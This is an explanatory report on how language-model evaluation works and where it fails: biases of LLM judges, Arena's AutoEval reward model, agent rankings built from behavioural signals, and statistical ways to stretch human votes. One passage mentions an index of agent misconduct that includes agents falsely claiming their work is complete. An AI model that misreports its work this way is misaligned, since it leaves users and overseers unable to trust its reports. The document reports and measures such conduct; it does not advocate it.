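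*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a strong link between summary length and verdicts. Four models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four LLM judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs where a judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models rewrote each summary to be close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%.

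The 74% doesn't show how much of the preference was bias, because nobody compared these verdicts with human ones and an extra 14 words can add an important finding to a short summary. In *RSI Arena*, people chose the longer of two chatbot answers 72% of the time.

Swapping the order of two summaries is a more conclusive test, because it can't change which is better. When the judges had to pick a winner, the swap changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. They tended to pick the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them declare a tie and having them assess separate criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Soumik found almost no position bias, but tested it with identical answers and allowed ties, so the judges didn't have to pick a winner.

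*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people and LLM judges both favour answers that cite a variety of sources. The preference was stronger in the judges, even though they couldn't open the sources to check them. Judges may also favour their own writing. Arena (2026) reported in September that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose it in about 51. Zarei and colleagues saw no such effect in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, so developers should test the judge they plan to use.

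As with tastes that human voters share, collecting more judgements won't remove these biases.

### AutoEval

Another substitute is a reward model trained on human votes. Arena has used one since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), to score new models before enough people have voted on them. The system, AutoEval, works in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts from its site, each with the two answers that visitors saw.
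2. The new model answers the same prompt, and its answer replaces one of the originals.
3. The reward model gives each answer a score and turns the difference into a fractional vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

The Bradley-Terry model's curve converts the difference in scores into a share of the vote. The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough human votes arrive.

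To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better model in pairs drawn from more than 40 models.

| Gap in live scores | How often AutoEval picked the better model |
|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% |
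| More than 10 points | Over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | The live votes can't separate the models either |

A correlation of 0.98 can still leave a typical error of about two places among 40 models. In November, adjacent models in the top 15 of Arena's text board were at most eight points apart, so AutoEval could probably place a new model near the top but not determine its exact rank. That is good enough for a developer choosing which of 20 variants to test further.

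### Why a reward model inherits voters' mistakes

The usual way to train a reward model on votes is to minimise

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score, r_chosen, rises above the rejected one's. It doesn't depend on why people chose an answer. If voters often prefer notes with an agenda and a wrong time over short, correct ones, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring agendas highly. It may even favor agendas more strongly than the voters do, as when Singhal's reward model turned a mild preference for long answers into a strong one.

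Testing the reward model against new votes won't reveal the mistakes it learned from earlier voters, because the new voters make the same ones. AutoEval's high correlation shows that it predicts Arena's votes well, so it also reproduces their weaknesses.

Frick and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human votes and how well they recognise correct answers. The best model matched 67% of human votes. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, that model chose the correct one 69% of the time on average, but only 59% of the time on hard science questions. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming problems.

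They also had reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers to each programming problem. As the number of answers grew, many of the reward models eventually chose worse code, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong answer that the model overrated. A developer who uses a reward model to pick among hundreds of model variants runs the same risk.

Reward models also go out of date. Arena says that people's expectations change and differences between models become subtler, so it trains them on recent votes as well as old ones. AutoEval therefore reduces the need for human votes on each new model but still depends on a steady supply of recent votes.

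### Agents that work for an hour

Comparing two short notes takes minutes, but comparing two agents can take a working day. On 22 November 2026, the top agent on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) was Claude Fable 5.2, whose median task took an hour and cost $33.11. Running two such agents for each user would cost about $66 a task.

Reading what the agents did would take even longer. When Arena launched its agent ranking in June 2026, about 32% of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input in the final turn. Reading 128,000 tokens at 250 words a minute takes about six and a half hours, and a side-by-side comparison would need two such sessions. Much of the text is code and program output that a user would skip, but users who skip it can miss mistakes. The two sessions would also diverge, since the user would give each agent different corrections.

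For these reasons, Arena's agent ranking uses behavioural signals from single sessions instead of votes. Arena calculates a model's effect on each signal as

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

If users confirm that a task is finished 72% of the time with one model, and the average across all models is 65%, that model's effect is +7 percentage points. Arena chooses the model at random, so no model should get easier tasks in the long run, and the difference can't come from users picking different models for different work.

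According to Arena (2026), the ranking now averages four of the original five signals, leaving out the one for attempts to use tools that don't exist. The choice of signals can change which model ranks first. On the coding index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first for task completion, but Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points.

Arena originally used simple rules to detect one of these signals, whether an agent's command had failed. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Since October 2026, an LLM judge has made this decision, so mistakes by an automated judge can now affect the agent ranking too.

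That month Arena also launched a separate index of misconduct by agents, including false claims that work is complete. User feedback can miss these claims.

Side-by-side votes still work for evaluating agents when people can judge the finished product. Two websites are easy to compare even if the sessions that produced them are unreadable. Raters could also have another agent do some of the testing. In November 2026, Arena described using agents that operate a computer to test finished applications. A model trained with only those agents' verdicts as its reward gained 50 Arena points.

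### Where human votes are still worth buying

Some decisions need few or no human votes. Tests can show whether code runs, and fact-checkers can catch many false claims. An automated judge or reward model can rule out clearly weaker variants. People are still needed to find out how they react to an answer, for example whether customers find a new tone patronising, and to test an automated judge on any language, task or style of answer that it hasn't handled before.

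An organiser can use a judge to make human votes go further without accepting its biases. The judge votes on all the pairs and people vote on a random sample of them. The combined estimate is

win rate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

Here H is the model's win rate among human voters, J_all and J_sample are its win rates according to the judge on all the pairs and on the sample, and λ is the judge's weight. Suppose people prefer the new model in 54% of the sampled pairs, while the judge prefers it in 60% of the sample but 58% of all pairs. The sample slightly favored the new model, so with a λ of 0.4 the estimate falls to 53.2%. The judge favors the new model more than people do, but this bias raises both of the judge's figures equally, so it cancels out.

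In a close contest, the best λ is about 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the judge agrees with people. Using the judge then reduces the number of human votes needed by a fraction of about λ².

| Judge's agreement with people | Best λ | Human votes needed to tell 55% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 780 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 660 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 280 |

Today's LLM judges agree with people on about 70% of close pairs, so this method saves only about a sixth of the votes. Using a judge to choose which models people compare saves many more.

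Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a chatbot. Testing each against the current version with 1,100 crowd votes would take 22,000 votes and cost £13,200. If a reward model first picks the best two, testing only those takes 2,200 votes and costs £1,320. The developer should spend another £120 on 200 votes for variants chosen at random from the 18 rejected ones. These votes are too few to rank the rejected variants, but if people like those variants much more than the two finalists, the reward model has been picking the wrong ones.
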